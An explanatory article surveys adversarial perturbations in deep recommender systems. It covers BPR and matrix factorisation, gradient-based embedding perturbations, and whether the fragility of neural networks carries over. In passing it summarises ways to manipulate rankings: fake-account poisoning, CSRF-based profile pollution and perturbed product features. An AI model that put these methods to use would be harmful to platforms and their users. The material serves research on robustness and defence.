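# Adversarial Perturbations in Deep Recommender Systems: Whether the Weakness of Neural Networks Carries Over

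## How recommenders rank items, and what an adversarial example is

A recommender system is software that picks items a particular person is likely to want, such as films or shoes, from a catalogue too large to read through. Many recommenders now contain neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of learned weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Neural networks that recognise images have a well-documented weakness. Someone can compute a change to a picture, too faint for a person to notice, that makes the network put the picture in the wrong class with high confidence. It is not obvious whether recommenders share this weakness. Most of them don't take images as input, and they produce an ordered list for one user, so "too faint to notice" and "wrong" must be redefined before the question can be answered.

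### From clicks to scores

Recommenders learn from explicit and implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating on Netflix or a press of the thumbs-up button on a TiVo video recorder (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). Implicit feedback is information users leave unintentionally, such as their purchases, browsing history and searches. It is much easier to collect because almost any website already logs it.

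Matrix factorisation (MF) is a standard way to turn such records into predictions. It gives every user and every item an embedding, a vector of learned numbers, and predicts how much user u wants item i by the inner product of the two vectors. In other words, it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results:

s(u, i) = pᵤ · qᵢ

Here pᵤ is the user's embedding and qᵢ is the item's. Koren and colleagues describe vectors with 20 to 100 entries. Training sets these entries, which sometimes have a recognizable meaning. In their simplified example, one axis runs from films aimed at women to films aimed at men, and the other from serious to escapist. An invented user, Gus, is in the male, escapist corner. His inner product with *Dumb and Dumber* is large and positive, and with *The Color Purple* it is large and negative. With *Braveheart*, which is male-oriented but serious, the two terms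 roughly cancel, and the model predicts an average rating.

Implicit feedback is hard to train on because it records only what people did. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) points out that the films a user has not watched include both films she would dislike and films she has yet to discover. A simple approach is to label every watched film 1 and every other film 0, then fit a model to the labels. A model flexible enough to fit these labels exactly would score every unwatched film 0, so it could not rank the films it is meant to choose between. The approach therefore works only with methods that prevent overfitting.

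Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR), the method that Rendle and colleagues propose, trains on comparisons. Its unit of data is a triplet (u, i, j): a user, an item she has interacted with, and an item she has not. The assumption is only that she prefers i to j. For each triplet the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is

−ln σ(s(u, i) − s(u, j)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which Rendle and colleagues interpret here as the probability that u prefers i to j. The method is called "Bayesian" because they multiply these probabilities over all triplets, treating users and pairs as independent, and then multiply the result by a prior under which the parameters are normally distributed around zero. The logarithm of this product is a sum of ln σ terms minus a penalty on large embeddings, and its negative is the loss.

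Suppose a film the user watched scores 1.3 and one she did not watch scores −0.1. The difference is 1.4, σ(1.4) is about 0.80, and the loss is 0.22. If the unwatched film scores 1.8 instead, the difference is −0.5 and the loss rises to 0.97. Training repeatedly draws a random triplet and adjusts the embeddings to widen the difference. The strength of the adjustment is 1 − σ of the difference, so it is about three times as great in the second case (0.62 against 0.20).

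The BPR loss is a smooth substitute for counting the pairs in the right order, which is what a common ranking statistic, the area under the ROC curve (AUC), does. The count stays flat until a pair flips and then jumps, so it gives training no slope to follow. The BPR loss provides a slope, but anyone who wants to make the ranking worse can follow it in the opposite direction.

He, He and colleagues (2018) observe in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* that a model trained with BPR classifies triplets (u, i, j) by whether item i should score above item j for user u. Ranking the two items in the wrong order is then the recommender's equivalent of misclassifying an image.

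### Lists, hits and NDCG

Users see a top-K list, which contains the K highest-scoring items they have not already consumed, but they never see the scores. In an example with invented numbers, a user has the embedding (1.0, −0.5) and the catalogue has five films left to rank.

| Film | Embedding | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2.0, 0.4) | 1.8 | 1 |
| B | (1.5, −0.2) | 1.6 | 2 |
| C | (0.8, −1.0) | 1.3 | 3 |
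| D | (0.2, 0.6) | −0.1 | 4 |
| E | (−1.0, 0.2) | −1.1 | 5 |

Researchers commonly evaluate such a ranking with a leave-one-out test. They remove one known interaction per user from the data (the latest, if the data have dates), train on the rest, and check where the removed item ranks. If this user's removed film is C, it makes the list and counts as a hit when K = 3, but not when K = 2. The hit ratio is the share of users whose removed item is a hit.

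NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) also takes position into account. An item at rank r contributes 1 / log₂(r + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.39 for fifth. An item outside the top K contributes nothing. Film C therefore contributes 0.5 at K = 3. If its score rose from 1.3 to 1.7, it would overtake B and contribute 0.63, while the hit ratio would stay the same. If its score fell below −0.1, both measures would drop to zero. When a user has several missing items, NDCG adds their contributions and divides by the total for the best possible order. With a single missing item, that divisor is 1. The reported figure is an average over users.

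Both measures depend only on order. Film A's score could double without changing what appears on the screen, but a shift of a little over 0.2 is enough to swap A and B. The damage from a small change therefore depends on how close the scores are near the list's cutoff, and in a catalogue of fifty thousand items they may be very close.

K is often larger than the number of items that fit on a screen. He et al. use 100, reasoning that practical recommenders tend to work in two stages. A first model selects some hundreds of candidates, and a second re-ranks them and shows the top few. The most important thing in the first stage is that the right item is selected at all.

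### Where neural networks come in

MF is a shallow model, and nothing so far involves a deep network. *A survey on Adversarial Recommender Systems* (Deldjoo, Di Noia and Merra, 2020) lists several uses of neural networks in recommenders. Some extract features. A pretrained image network, for example, turns a product photograph into a vector, which the recommender uses alongside or inside the item's embedding. Others compute the score. MF assumes that a plain inner product of the user and item embeddings can explain what people choose, while a neural recommender replaces it with several layers that can represent more complicated interactions between the two. Sequence models process a user's clicks in order and predict the next one. Language models, the newest of these, rank items from text such as titles, descriptions or a written account of the user's history. The inputs differ across these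 networks. An image extractor takes pixels, like the classifiers in the next part, while a neural scoring function typically starts from ID numbers and looks up their embeddings in a table.

### The discovery in image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported the weakness in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give it a different label of their choosing. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so they approximated the solution with a general-purpose optimiser, balancing the size of the change against the network's loss on the wrong label. The method worked reliably. In one example, reproduced in the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), the network AlexNet mistakes a dog for an ostrich. The altered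 inputs became known as adversarial examples. An adversarial perturbation is the change itself, which is bounded in size and chosen to make the model's output as wrong as possible.

*A Boundary Tilting Perspective* (2016) describes the puzzle. A network that classifies new photographs accurately must have learned to separate the classes, yet a tiny change to any photograph seems to be enough to move it into another class.

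A perturbation computed for one network also often fooled another with a different architecture, or one trained on different images. Shallow softmax regression, which is just a set of weighted sums of the pixels, had the same weakness, so the problem was not confined to deep networks.

### The sign-gradient formula

The optimiser was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step:

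η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the loss that the network, with parameters θ, incurs on image x when the correct label is y. Training computes the gradient of J with respect to the parameters, which is the slope of the loss along each one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the loss. The formula keeps only that direction for each pixel and multiplies it by the same small amount ε. The attacker then adds the result, η, to the image. Computing η takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

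Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda, which the network GoogLeNet classifies as a gibbon with high confidence after the step. The ε was .007, so each pixel changed by about the smallest amount that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

Keeping only the sign of the gradient is the right choice if no coordinate may move by more than ε, the perturbation budget. If ε instead limits the total length of the perturbation, the best single step is ε times the gradient divided by its own length. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists both variants. For a gradient of (3, −4) and ε = 0.1, the sign version gives (0.1, −0.1) and the length version gives (0.06, −0.08). The difference is small in two dimensions but grows with the number of coordinates. GoogLeNet's input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, so a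 sign step with ε = 0.007 has a total length of about 2.7. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only if the report of it also states which rule was used and what was perturbed.

### Why it works: the linear explanation

When these results appeared, many people suspected that deep networks were too nonlinear and had wild pockets between the training images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued the reverse. Take a model that computes nothing more than a weighted sum w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the sum by w · η. If no coordinate may move by more than ε, the largest possible change comes from moving every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and it equals

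ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n

where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of coordinates. The limit on each coordinate stays at ε however large n gets, while the effect on the sum grows with n.

If ε is 0.007 and every weight has absolute value 0.05, each coordinate contributes 0.00035 to the change in the score. The computed perturbation then moves the score by about 0.02 with 64 coordinates and by about 53 with 150,528. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. If each coordinate moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of coordinates, n, and is about 0.14 in the larger case. The computed perturbation thus moves the score √n times as far as noise does, a factor of 8 for 64 coordinates and about 388 for 150,528. Embeddings usually have tens or hundreds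 of entries, so on this account a computed change to one embedding should still do more harm than noise, but by a much smaller margin than in images.

This argument is incomplete because the unperturbed score w · x may also grow with n, and whether the class changes depends on the size of the shift relative to the distance to the boundary. The formula therefore shows that a linear model can be fragile, but it takes an experiment to show that a trained one is. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a purely linear classifier, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after a sign step with ε = .25 (pixels run from 0 to 1). For this model, the formula gives the exact worst perturbation for a given ε, not an approximation. An ε of .25 is plainly visible, unlike the change to the panda, but people can still read the digits easily.

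On the full set of ten digits, at the same ε, a shallow softmax classifier got 99.9% of the examples wrong, more than the 89.4% for a maxout network, a deep model of the time. The maxout network was more confident in its mistakes, at 97.6% on average against 79.3%. An RBF network, which responds strongly only near a learned centre point, got 55.4% wrong, but its average confidence was 1.2%, reflecting how unfamiliar the inputs were.

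Linearity also helps explain why perturbations carry over from one network to another. If networks trained on the same task all come to resemble roughly the same linear classifier, a perturbation that causes errors in one should cause errors in the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving a softmax classifier adversarial examples computed against the maxout network. When both models were wrong, they output the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The RBF network, which is far less linear, matched the maxout network's wrong digit in 54.3% of such cases.

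The explanation remains in dispute for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves linearly near an image. Common networks consist of many linear pieces, and the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of them. Sign-gradient directions crossed more pieces than random directions did. This refutes the strict assumption, but the pieces may still slope in similar enough directions for one gradient to point the right way, and the success of the one-step method suggests that something like this holds. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective* instead proposes that the learned boundary lies close to the real images, tilted along directions in which those images barely vary. The arithmetic does hold for linear models, and MF is linear in a user's embedding as long as the items' embeddings stay fixed.

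### What an attacker can touch, and what an attacker knows

A perturbation is a threat only if an attacker can deliver it to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker interferes with the training itself, for instance by inserting false data. A seller in a web shop attempts evasion by doctoring the photograph of a product already on sale, and poisoning by opening a thousand fake accounts to click on the product before the model is next retrained. Poisoning is an old worry for recommenders, and Koren and colleagues already mention users who try to tilt the ratings of certain items. Gradient perturbations of embeddings fit neither category well, because they alter numbers stored inside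 the model, which no customer or seller can reach.

NIST also classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including the architecture and the training data. The plain sign-gradient formula is a white-box attack because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters. NIST calls these assumptions very strong, but says the main reason to study such attacks is to test a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. Because perturbations can transfer between networks, the attacker can still train a substitute model, compute a perturbation on it, and try it on the target.

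In a gray-box attack, which lies between the two, the attacker knows some parts of the system. NIST singles out the case in which the attacker knows how the system turns raw data into features, and this can easily happen with recommenders. If a shop runs its product photographs through a published image network, anyone who finds out which one can download it and compute gradients on it without seeing any user's embedding.

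## What it means for a recommender to inherit the weakness

Surveys often state as a plain fact that recommenders inherit the fragility of neural networks. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024), for example, describes recommenders built on deep networks as particularly susceptible to attack, because minor, unnoticeable changes in the input can significantly alter the output. The next sentence has the attacker creating fake user profiles, which is a different activity and works for different reasons. Written out, the reasoning behind the claim has five lines:

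1. Neural networks are fragile: a small computed change to the input can make the output badly wrong.
2. Recommenders contain such networks, or learn in much the same way.
3. Therefore recommenders are fragile.
4. An adversary can reach the input to which a recommender is fragile.
5. Therefore recommenders in use are open to attack.

### The evidence each line needs

Line 1 is well established for image classifiers, but the experiments that established it changed pixels, whose brightness can vary almost continuously. Most recommenders take other inputs, so line 1 needs to be demonstrated on those inputs too.

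Line 2 claims that a recommender contains a neural network and that it learns in the same way as a classifier. Anyone who has the recommender's design can check the first claim, but the second is an analogy. He and colleagues drew it for BPR and pointed out that many other ranking methods also train on a classification function. They inferred that ranking models very likely lack robustness as well. The analogy is a good reason to test that inference by experiment, but it can't replace the test.

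Line 3 can be false even if the first two lines are true, because a system with a fragile part is not always fragile as a whole. A recommender may combine a product's image vector with an embedding learned from thousands of clicks, and the clicks may outweigh a change to the image. Deldjoo and colleagues point out that recommendations depend on the behaviour of many similar users. This may make them steadier than the classification of a single image, or it may let an attack on one user affect similar users. Only a test of the whole recommender can show which effect is larger. Researchers have to perturb something, measure the drop in NDCG or the hit ratio, and compare it with the drop from a random change of the same size, since a large drop may only mean that the change was large.

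Line 4 makes a claim about access, which measurements of a model's accuracy can't support. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) ask security researchers to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether attacker or defender moves first. They complain that papers on defences had mostly studied abstract games unrelated to any specific security concern.

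Line 5 needs still more evidence, because a model in use is one part of a larger system. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out that a real adversary of a machine learning system has to get past the whole pipeline. In a recommender, that may include candidate selection, re-ranking and fraud filters. Records of real attacks would be the best evidence, but they are scarce even in neighbouring fields. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that there is no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade such software. It explains this partly by the fact that outsiders can't see a detector's gradients and have no ready way to query it. That applies only partly to recommenders, since a seller can upload a new photograph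 and watch where the product ranks.

### An ID has no near neighbours

He and colleagues had trouble applying the image method to their recommender because its inputs are a user ID and an item ID, neither of which can be changed by a small amount.

*Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes how a typical neural recommender, NeuMF, takes in a user's ID as a one-hot vector. This vector has one entry per user, all 0 except for a single 1, and the network uses the position of the 1 to look up that user's embedding. Any two one-hot vectors differ in exactly two entries, so all users are the same distance (√2) apart, and no change of ID is smaller than any other. For example, user 41 is as far from user 42 as from user 5,000.

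Changing the ID can also change which ranking is correct. The network's label for the altered panda picture counts as a mistake because the picture still shows a panda. But if someone replaces user u with user u′ in a triplet, the triplet is about another person, who may prefer the other film. Deldjoo and colleagues describe the same obstacle (an ID plus a small δ may be a new user's ID) and leave open how designers of attacks on recommenders should interpret the requirement that a change be imperceptible to humans.

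Adding 0.01 at user 42's position in user 41's one-hot vector would add a hundredth of user 42's embedding to user 41's. No website accepts such a fractional input, and researchers can make the same change to the embedding directly.

### Moving the perturbation to the embeddings

This is what He and colleagues did. They left the IDs alone and added a small vector to each embedding, so that the score became

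s′(u, i) = (pᵤ + δᵤ) · (qᵢ + δᵢ)

where no δ may be longer than ε. They chose the δ vectors to increase the BPR loss as much as possible, using the gradient, and found that ranking accuracy fell much further than under random vectors of the same length.

The perturbation changes embeddings, which are parameters of the model rather than inputs. Changing one film's embedding therefore affects that film's score for every user, whereas changing a photograph affects only the classification of that photograph.

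Other researchers followed, and Deldjoo and colleagues list 17 studies of attacks on recommendation accuracy and defences against them. Eleven of them perturb user and item embeddings, and two alter user profiles. *DrEM* (2026) describes later variants, including one that adds noise to the outputs of a network's hidden layers.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) had already done the same for text in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. Words, like IDs, can't be changed by small amounts, so they perturbed word embeddings while training a classifier. The best version of the method reduced the error rate on a standard set of film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%. A perturbed embedding corresponds to no word, and an adversary presumably can't access the embedding layer, so they proposed the method only as regularisation, a way to stop a model from fitting its training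 data too closely, and not as a defence against an adversary.

An experiment on language models supports their first point. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes how researchers perturbed the embeddings of an input text, then looked up the nearest token (a word or piece of a word) to each perturbed vector. In every task, the nearest token was the original one. The researchers take this to explain why the perturbations are largely imperceptible at the level of tokens. It also means that an attacker could not have got the same effect by typing different text.

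It is hard to say what counts as a "small" perturbation here as well, because its effect depends on the scale of the embeddings. In MF, doubling every user's embedding and halving every item's leaves all the scores unchanged, but a shift of size ε in an item's embedding can then change its scores twice as much. Take the user from the earlier example, with embedding (1.0, −0.5), for whom film A scores 1.8 and film B scores 1.6. Moving B's embedding by 0.1 in the direction of the user's embedding raises B's score to 1.71, which is not enough to overtake A. After the rescaling, the user's embedding is (2.0, −1.0), and the same shift raises B's score to 1.82, which is enough. In practice the penalty on large embeddings in the BPR loss determines the scale, but researchers choose how strong that penalty is. Miyato and colleagues normalised their word embeddings for a related reason: a model could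 otherwise make any perturbation insignificant by learning very large embeddings.

### A test of the model, not an attack on it

Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about recommenders in *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*. They write that the perturbations are meant to test whether training has produced parameters for which a small variation causes a drastic loss of accuracy, not to represent an adversary who enters the system and changes its parameters. They suggest such a variation might occur when the operator updates the model to add new users or products.

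This gives the test a purpose even without an attacker, but the perturbation differs from a real update. An update moves the embeddings in directions that reduce the loss on the new data, while the perturbation moves them in the direction that increases the loss on the existing data fastest. Real updates probably do less harm and may do none, so the perturbation is better read as an estimate of the worst case for a shift of a given size than as a forecast. A forecast would require comparing embeddings from before and after real updates to see how far they moved and in which directions.

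He and colleagues were concerned instead with generalisation. They asked how small perturbations could confuse a model so badly if it predicted preferences well, and concluded that the model must have learned a complicated function that overfits its training data. This conclusion is also about the quality of the model and does not depend on line 4.

Perturbing a recommender's embeddings measures how stable the model is when its own parameters shift, but the vocabulary used in the literature makes this easy to confuse with resistance to attack. Anelli and colleagues open with adversaries who might steer recommendations to reduce trust in a competitor's platform. *A Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022) lists perturbations of model parameters separately from perturbations of content such as reviews, but presents both as ways to undermine a recommender. *Trustworthy Recommendation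 in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) divides robustness into resistance to deliberate manipulation, tolerance of noisy interaction data, and the ability to cope with data unlike the training data. Perturbing embeddings measures none of these three directly, and whether stability under parameter shifts predicts any of them is an empirical question.

### Three senses of inheritance

"Inherit" therefore has more than one meaning in this literature. In the literal sense, a recommender is fragile because it contains a fragile network. For example, someone perturbs a product photograph, the shop's image network turns it into a misleading vector, and the recommender uses that vector to rank the product. Line 2 is then true by design, and line 4 is plausible because sellers supply the photographs. The open question is how much of the error reaches the final list.

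*Band Together* (Xian, Yang and Yu, 2026) studies a threat of this kind, in which an attacker alters a product's image and description to get it into as many users' top-K lists as possible. For each user, Xian, Yang and Yu subtract the score of the item in K-th place from the product's score, pass the difference through the sigmoid function, and then average the results across users. They choose the perturbation to maximise this average. When they applied it to products with at most five recorded interactions, the products appeared in users' top 50 significantly more often on all three of their Amazon datasets.

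However, they perturbed the vectors extracted from the images and text, not the images and text themselves. They also assumed full access to the model, as a worst case. They limited the length of each perturbation "for imperceptibility", but a limit on a feature vector can't guarantee that. Someone would have to find a photograph that produces the perturbed vector and check that it looks like the original. The experiment shows that errors in the features affect the recommendations, which is only half of literal inheritance.

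He and colleagues tested inheritance by analogy. Matrix factorization (MF) contains no image network or other deep network whose errors could be passed on. It resembles an image classifier in that the gradient of a loss gives a direction in which a small step does unusual damage. A positive result supports a narrow version of line 3, that the recommender is fragile to shifts in its own parameters, but does not support line 4.

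Finally, a recommender can itself be a language model, in which case it has whatever weaknesses language models have with altered text, without any transfer between systems. *HASTE* (2026) describes a common design, generative recommendation, in which a language model reads the user's history and generates the identifier of the item to recommend, one code at a time.

These identifiers are often semantic IDs, which reduce the obstacle that stopped He and colleagues. An ordinary ID is an arbitrary number. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) explains that to make a semantic ID, the system uses a language model to turn the item's text or video into an embedding, then converts the embedding into a short sequence of codes. In one common method, the system finds the vector in a fixed codebook that is closest to the embedding, records that vector's number, subtracts the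 vector from the embedding, and repeats with the remainder. *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) reports that Google, Kuaishou and Meta have also deployed semantic IDs as input features in more conventional ranking models.

An ID computed from content can change when the content does. In *Understanding Semantic IDs*, Li (2026) compared alternative descriptions of the same items. The alternative description still retrieved the right item first in 99.57% of controlled cases, yet 38.4% of the exact semantic IDs changed. Someone who writes a product's description may therefore be able to change its ID without changing what the description means. This does not yet show that an attacker could do harm, because the alternative descriptions were not computed as attacks and an item with a new ID may rank as well as before.

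### What can be perturbed, and by whom

| What changes | Who could change it | Does "small" have a human meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| User and item embeddings | The operator, through training and updates; outsiders only indirectly, through the training data | No. It is a distance between learned vectors. |
| Features extracted from images or text | The operator; a seller only by changing the image or text | No, unless someone finds a real image or text that produces the new features. |
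| Pixels of a product photograph | The seller, or anyone else who can upload photographs | Yes. People can compare the two pictures. |
| Item text | The seller; customers, where the system reads reviews | Partly. A reader can see any edit, so "small" has to mean that the text keeps its sense and still sounds natural. |
| A user's interaction history | The user; an attacker who can act through her browser | Partly. One can count the altered clicks, but a single click may matter a lot. |

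The last row shows that discrete inputs can still allow small changes. A user ID can't be changed slightly, but an attacker can replace one click in a history of fifty. Huang and colleagues call this profile pollution. The attacker uses cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send requests to another site where she is logged in, so that the site records actions she never took. They cite work by Xing and colleagues that found YouTube, Amazon and Google vulnerable, but they consider the method hard to use at scale. Gradients can help the attacker choose which click to replace. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025), a study of recommenders that process clicks in order, describes an earlier method that uses gradients to find the fragile items in a history and then replaces them with other real items.

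An attacker may also not need the change to be small. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish between changes that nobody can notice, changes that only have to preserve the content, and inputs that only have to look unsuspicious. In their example of a content-preserving attack, someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to get past an automatic filter. Viewers can see the cropping and don't mind. Similarly, shoppers have no original to compare with a seller's current photograph of a shoe. The seller can therefore take a completely new one. A very small ε may understate how much a seller can change a photograph, while any ε on an embedding describes a change a seller can't make at all.

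### Why fake profiles are a separate problem

Poisoning with fake accounts needs much less access. In *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), fake users interact with both the promoted product and a "trigger" item that is easier to recommend to the targeted people. A recommender trained on this data links the two items, which makes the promoted product easier to recommend to those people too. Mao and colleagues used as few fake accounts as 0.05% of the user base, which would be 500 accounts on a platform with a million users. At that level, on Amazon book data, the promoted product reached the top 20 for 0.38% of the real users evaluated, while the closest comparable earlier method never got it there. They did not test the attack against a live platform's full defences, such as registration limits and bot detection.

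The recommender in this experiment was WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation, but Mao and colleagues describe the mechanism as depending on the data rather than on any particular architecture. The model learns correctly from false records, so a model whose scores barely moved under any small perturbation could learn the same false link. Poisoning can therefore threaten recommenders in use even if lines 1 to 3 are all false.

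## How embedding perturbations are computed and what they do

A researcher needs only the trained model and its training loss to perturb a recommender's embeddings. For matrix factorisation, the calculation is short enough to do by hand, and many of the later experimental results follow from it.

### From the loss to three directions

He et al. look for the changes to a trained model's embeddings that most increase the BPR loss, while keeping each embedding within distance ε of its trained position.

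Finding the exact maximum is hard. The score multiplies two vectors that are both moving, and the loss passes the result through a nonlinear function. He and colleagues therefore use the linear approximation that Goodfellow and colleagues applied to images. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to one embedding, a small change δ in that embedding changes the loss by about

g · δ = ‖g‖ · ‖δ‖ · cos(angle between g and δ)

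where ‖g‖ is the length of g. This is largest when δ points the same way as g and uses the whole budget:

δ = ε · g / ‖g‖

The names in this literature can mislead. He and colleagues call their limit a "max-norm constraint", which usually means a limit on each coordinate, but their formula limits the perturbation's ordinary length. Later papers call the method FGSM, short for "fast gradient sign method", although it does not take signs. With the 64-entry embeddings He and colleagues used, a true sign step with ε = 0.5 moves every entry by 0.5 and has a length of 4, eight times the length of the step they took.

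For a single triplet (u, i, j), the loss depends on the embeddings only through the margin, which is the liked item's score minus the other item's:

s(u, i) − s(u, j) = pᵤ · (qᵢ − qⱼ)

The loss rises when the margin falls, so each vector should move in the direction that shrinks the margin fastest:

- the user's vector pᵤ moves along −(qᵢ − qⱼ), away from the liked item and towards the other one;
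- the liked item's vector qᵢ moves along −pᵤ;
- the other item's vector qⱼ moves along +pᵤ.

The gradient also contains the factor 1 − σ(margin), which scales each training update. Dividing the gradient by its length cancels this factor when there is only one triplet, but with many triplets the factor weights each one's contribution. If a user has one pair with a margin of 0.2 and another with a margin of 3, the weights are 0.45 and 0.05, so the close pair has about nine times as much influence on the direction in which the user's vector is perturbed.

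An item's step also combines contributions from many users. Users who liked the item push it away from their own vectors, and users for whom it served as the unchosen item pull it towards theirs. A popular film therefore tends to move away from its audience, while an obscure one tends to move towards people who never chose it.

In a neural recommender, the three directions no longer have such simple forms, but backpropagation still gives the gradient and the rest of the formula is unchanged. *Directional Adversarial Training for Recommender Systems* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) applied the formula this way to GMF, a model that passes user and item embeddings through a neural layer.

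### A worked example

Take a user and two films in two dimensions, with ε = 0.1.

| Vector | Before | Direction of the step | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, pᵤ | (1, 0) | (−0.2, 0.1) | (0.911, 0.045) |
| Liked film, qᵢ | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, 0.8) |
| Other film, qⱼ | (0.4, 0.9) | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.9) |

Before the step, the liked film scores 0.6 and the other film 0.4, so the margin is 0.2. Afterwards, the films have the same first coordinate, the liked film is 0.1 behind on the second, and the margin is 0.045 × (−0.1), or about −0.0045. The loss has risen only from 0.598 to 0.695, but the user would now see the wrong film listed first.

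The linear approximation predicts a slightly larger fall. The margin's gradient has length 0.224 with respect to the user's vector and length 1 with respect to each film's, so the predicted fall is 0.1 × (0.224 + 1 + 1) = 0.222 and the predicted margin is −0.022. The gap of 0.018 comes from a term that the approximation leaves out, the product of the user's change and the films' changes:

δᵤ · (δᵢ − δⱼ) = (−0.089, 0.045) · (−0.2, 0) = 0.018

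This bilinear term is positive for every pair that starts in the right order, so it slightly weakens the perturbation. This happens because the formula computes each vector's step as if the other vectors stayed fixed.

A second calculation from the new position can correct for this. The two films now differ only in their second coordinate, so the user's vector should move only along the second axis, and its earlier movement along the first was wasted. The best possible placement within the same three balls gives a margin of about −0.011, compared with −0.0045 after one step. For a single triplet, such corrections can lower the margin by at most a further 4ε², which is 0.04 here.

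### Why random noise does so little

The square-root advantage of computed changes over noise, derived earlier for a limit on each pixel, also holds when the limit is on the length of the change to an embedding. The computed change lies entirely along the harmful direction. A random change spreads its squared length evenly, on average, over all K directions, so typically only 1/√K of its length lies along the harmful one. For one vector, the worst-case shift is therefore about √K times the typical random shift, or 8 times when K is 64.

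If the vectors in the example had 64 entries but the same lengths and margin, the computed step would still reduce the margin by about 0.22, according to the linear estimate. Random steps on all three vectors would typically move the margin by about 0.018, up or down, so flipping a margin of 0.2 would take a shift about eleven times the typical size. The computed step's effect is 12 times the typical random effect, rather than 8 times, because the three computed changes add up while the three random ones partly cancel.

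This argument applies to almost any model with a gradient, regardless of what the model has learned or how well it generalises. He et al. use random noise as a baseline and propose that a model is "not that robust" if a perturbation of the same size can do much more damage. By that criterion alone, hardly any model with long embeddings would count as robust. The comparison is still a useful control for perturbation size, but the informative result is how much damage a perturbation does at a given ε and how that compares with the damage to other models.

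### What He and colleagues measured

Their two most relevant datasets come from Gowalla, a location-based social network, and Pinterest. The Gowalla data contain about 1.25 million check-ins by 54,156 users at 52,400 venues, and the Pinterest data contain about 1.5 million interactions between 55,187 users and 9,916 images. He and colleagues trained the model until it stopped improving, perturbed all the user and item embeddings at once, and measured NDCG@100 on one held-out interaction per user. To compute the gradient, they paired each recorded interaction with one randomly drawn item that the user had not interacted with, because the full set of triplets would be enormous.

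On Gowalla at ε = 0.4, random noise reduced NDCG by 1.6% and the computed perturbation reduced it by 21.2%, about 13 times as much. At ε = 1, the computed perturbation reduced it by 55.4%.

The factor of 13 depends on ε and is not very informative without it. Anelli and colleagues, recounting the same experiment, put the effect of random noise at ε = 1 at about 10%, which makes the factor between 5 and 6. When ε rose 2.5-fold, from 0.4 to 1, the computed damage rose 2.6-fold, roughly in proportion. The random damage rose about sixfold, close to the square of 2.5. Two values of ε are too few to establish a trend, but there is a natural explanation. Random noise raises a held-out item's score as often as it lowers it, so most of the effect cancels across users and only a smaller, second-order loss remains. If so, the factor would be even larger for ε below 0.4.

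He and colleagues also report the damage at three larger budgets, including on a third dataset, Yelp, which contains ratings of businesses:

| Dataset | NDCG@100 before | Change at ε = 0.5 | Change at ε = 1 | Change at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.0420 | −22.1% | −42.7% | −63.8% |
| Pinterest | 0.0886 | −9.5% | −25.1% | −55.7% |
| Gowalla | 0.1878 | −26.3% | −53.0% | −78.0% |

The Gowalla figure at ε = 1 is 53.0% here and 55.4% in the paper's first experiment. This gap is unimportant and could come from a different random draw of the paired items or a slightly different trained model. The differences between the datasets are larger. At ε = 0.5, the perturbation did almost three times as much relative damage on Gowalla as on Pinterest, even though the models were of the same kind and had the same embedding size.

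### Does the damage show overfitting?

He et al. take this damage as a sign that the model has learned a complicated function that overfits its training data. One of their two main observations seems to support this, since the perturbations appear to hurt performance much more on new data than on the training data. At ε = 1 on Gowalla, the share of training pairs in the right order fell by 5.1%, while NDCG on the held-out items fell by 55.4%. On Pinterest at ε = 2, the corresponding falls were 10.1% and 57.8%.

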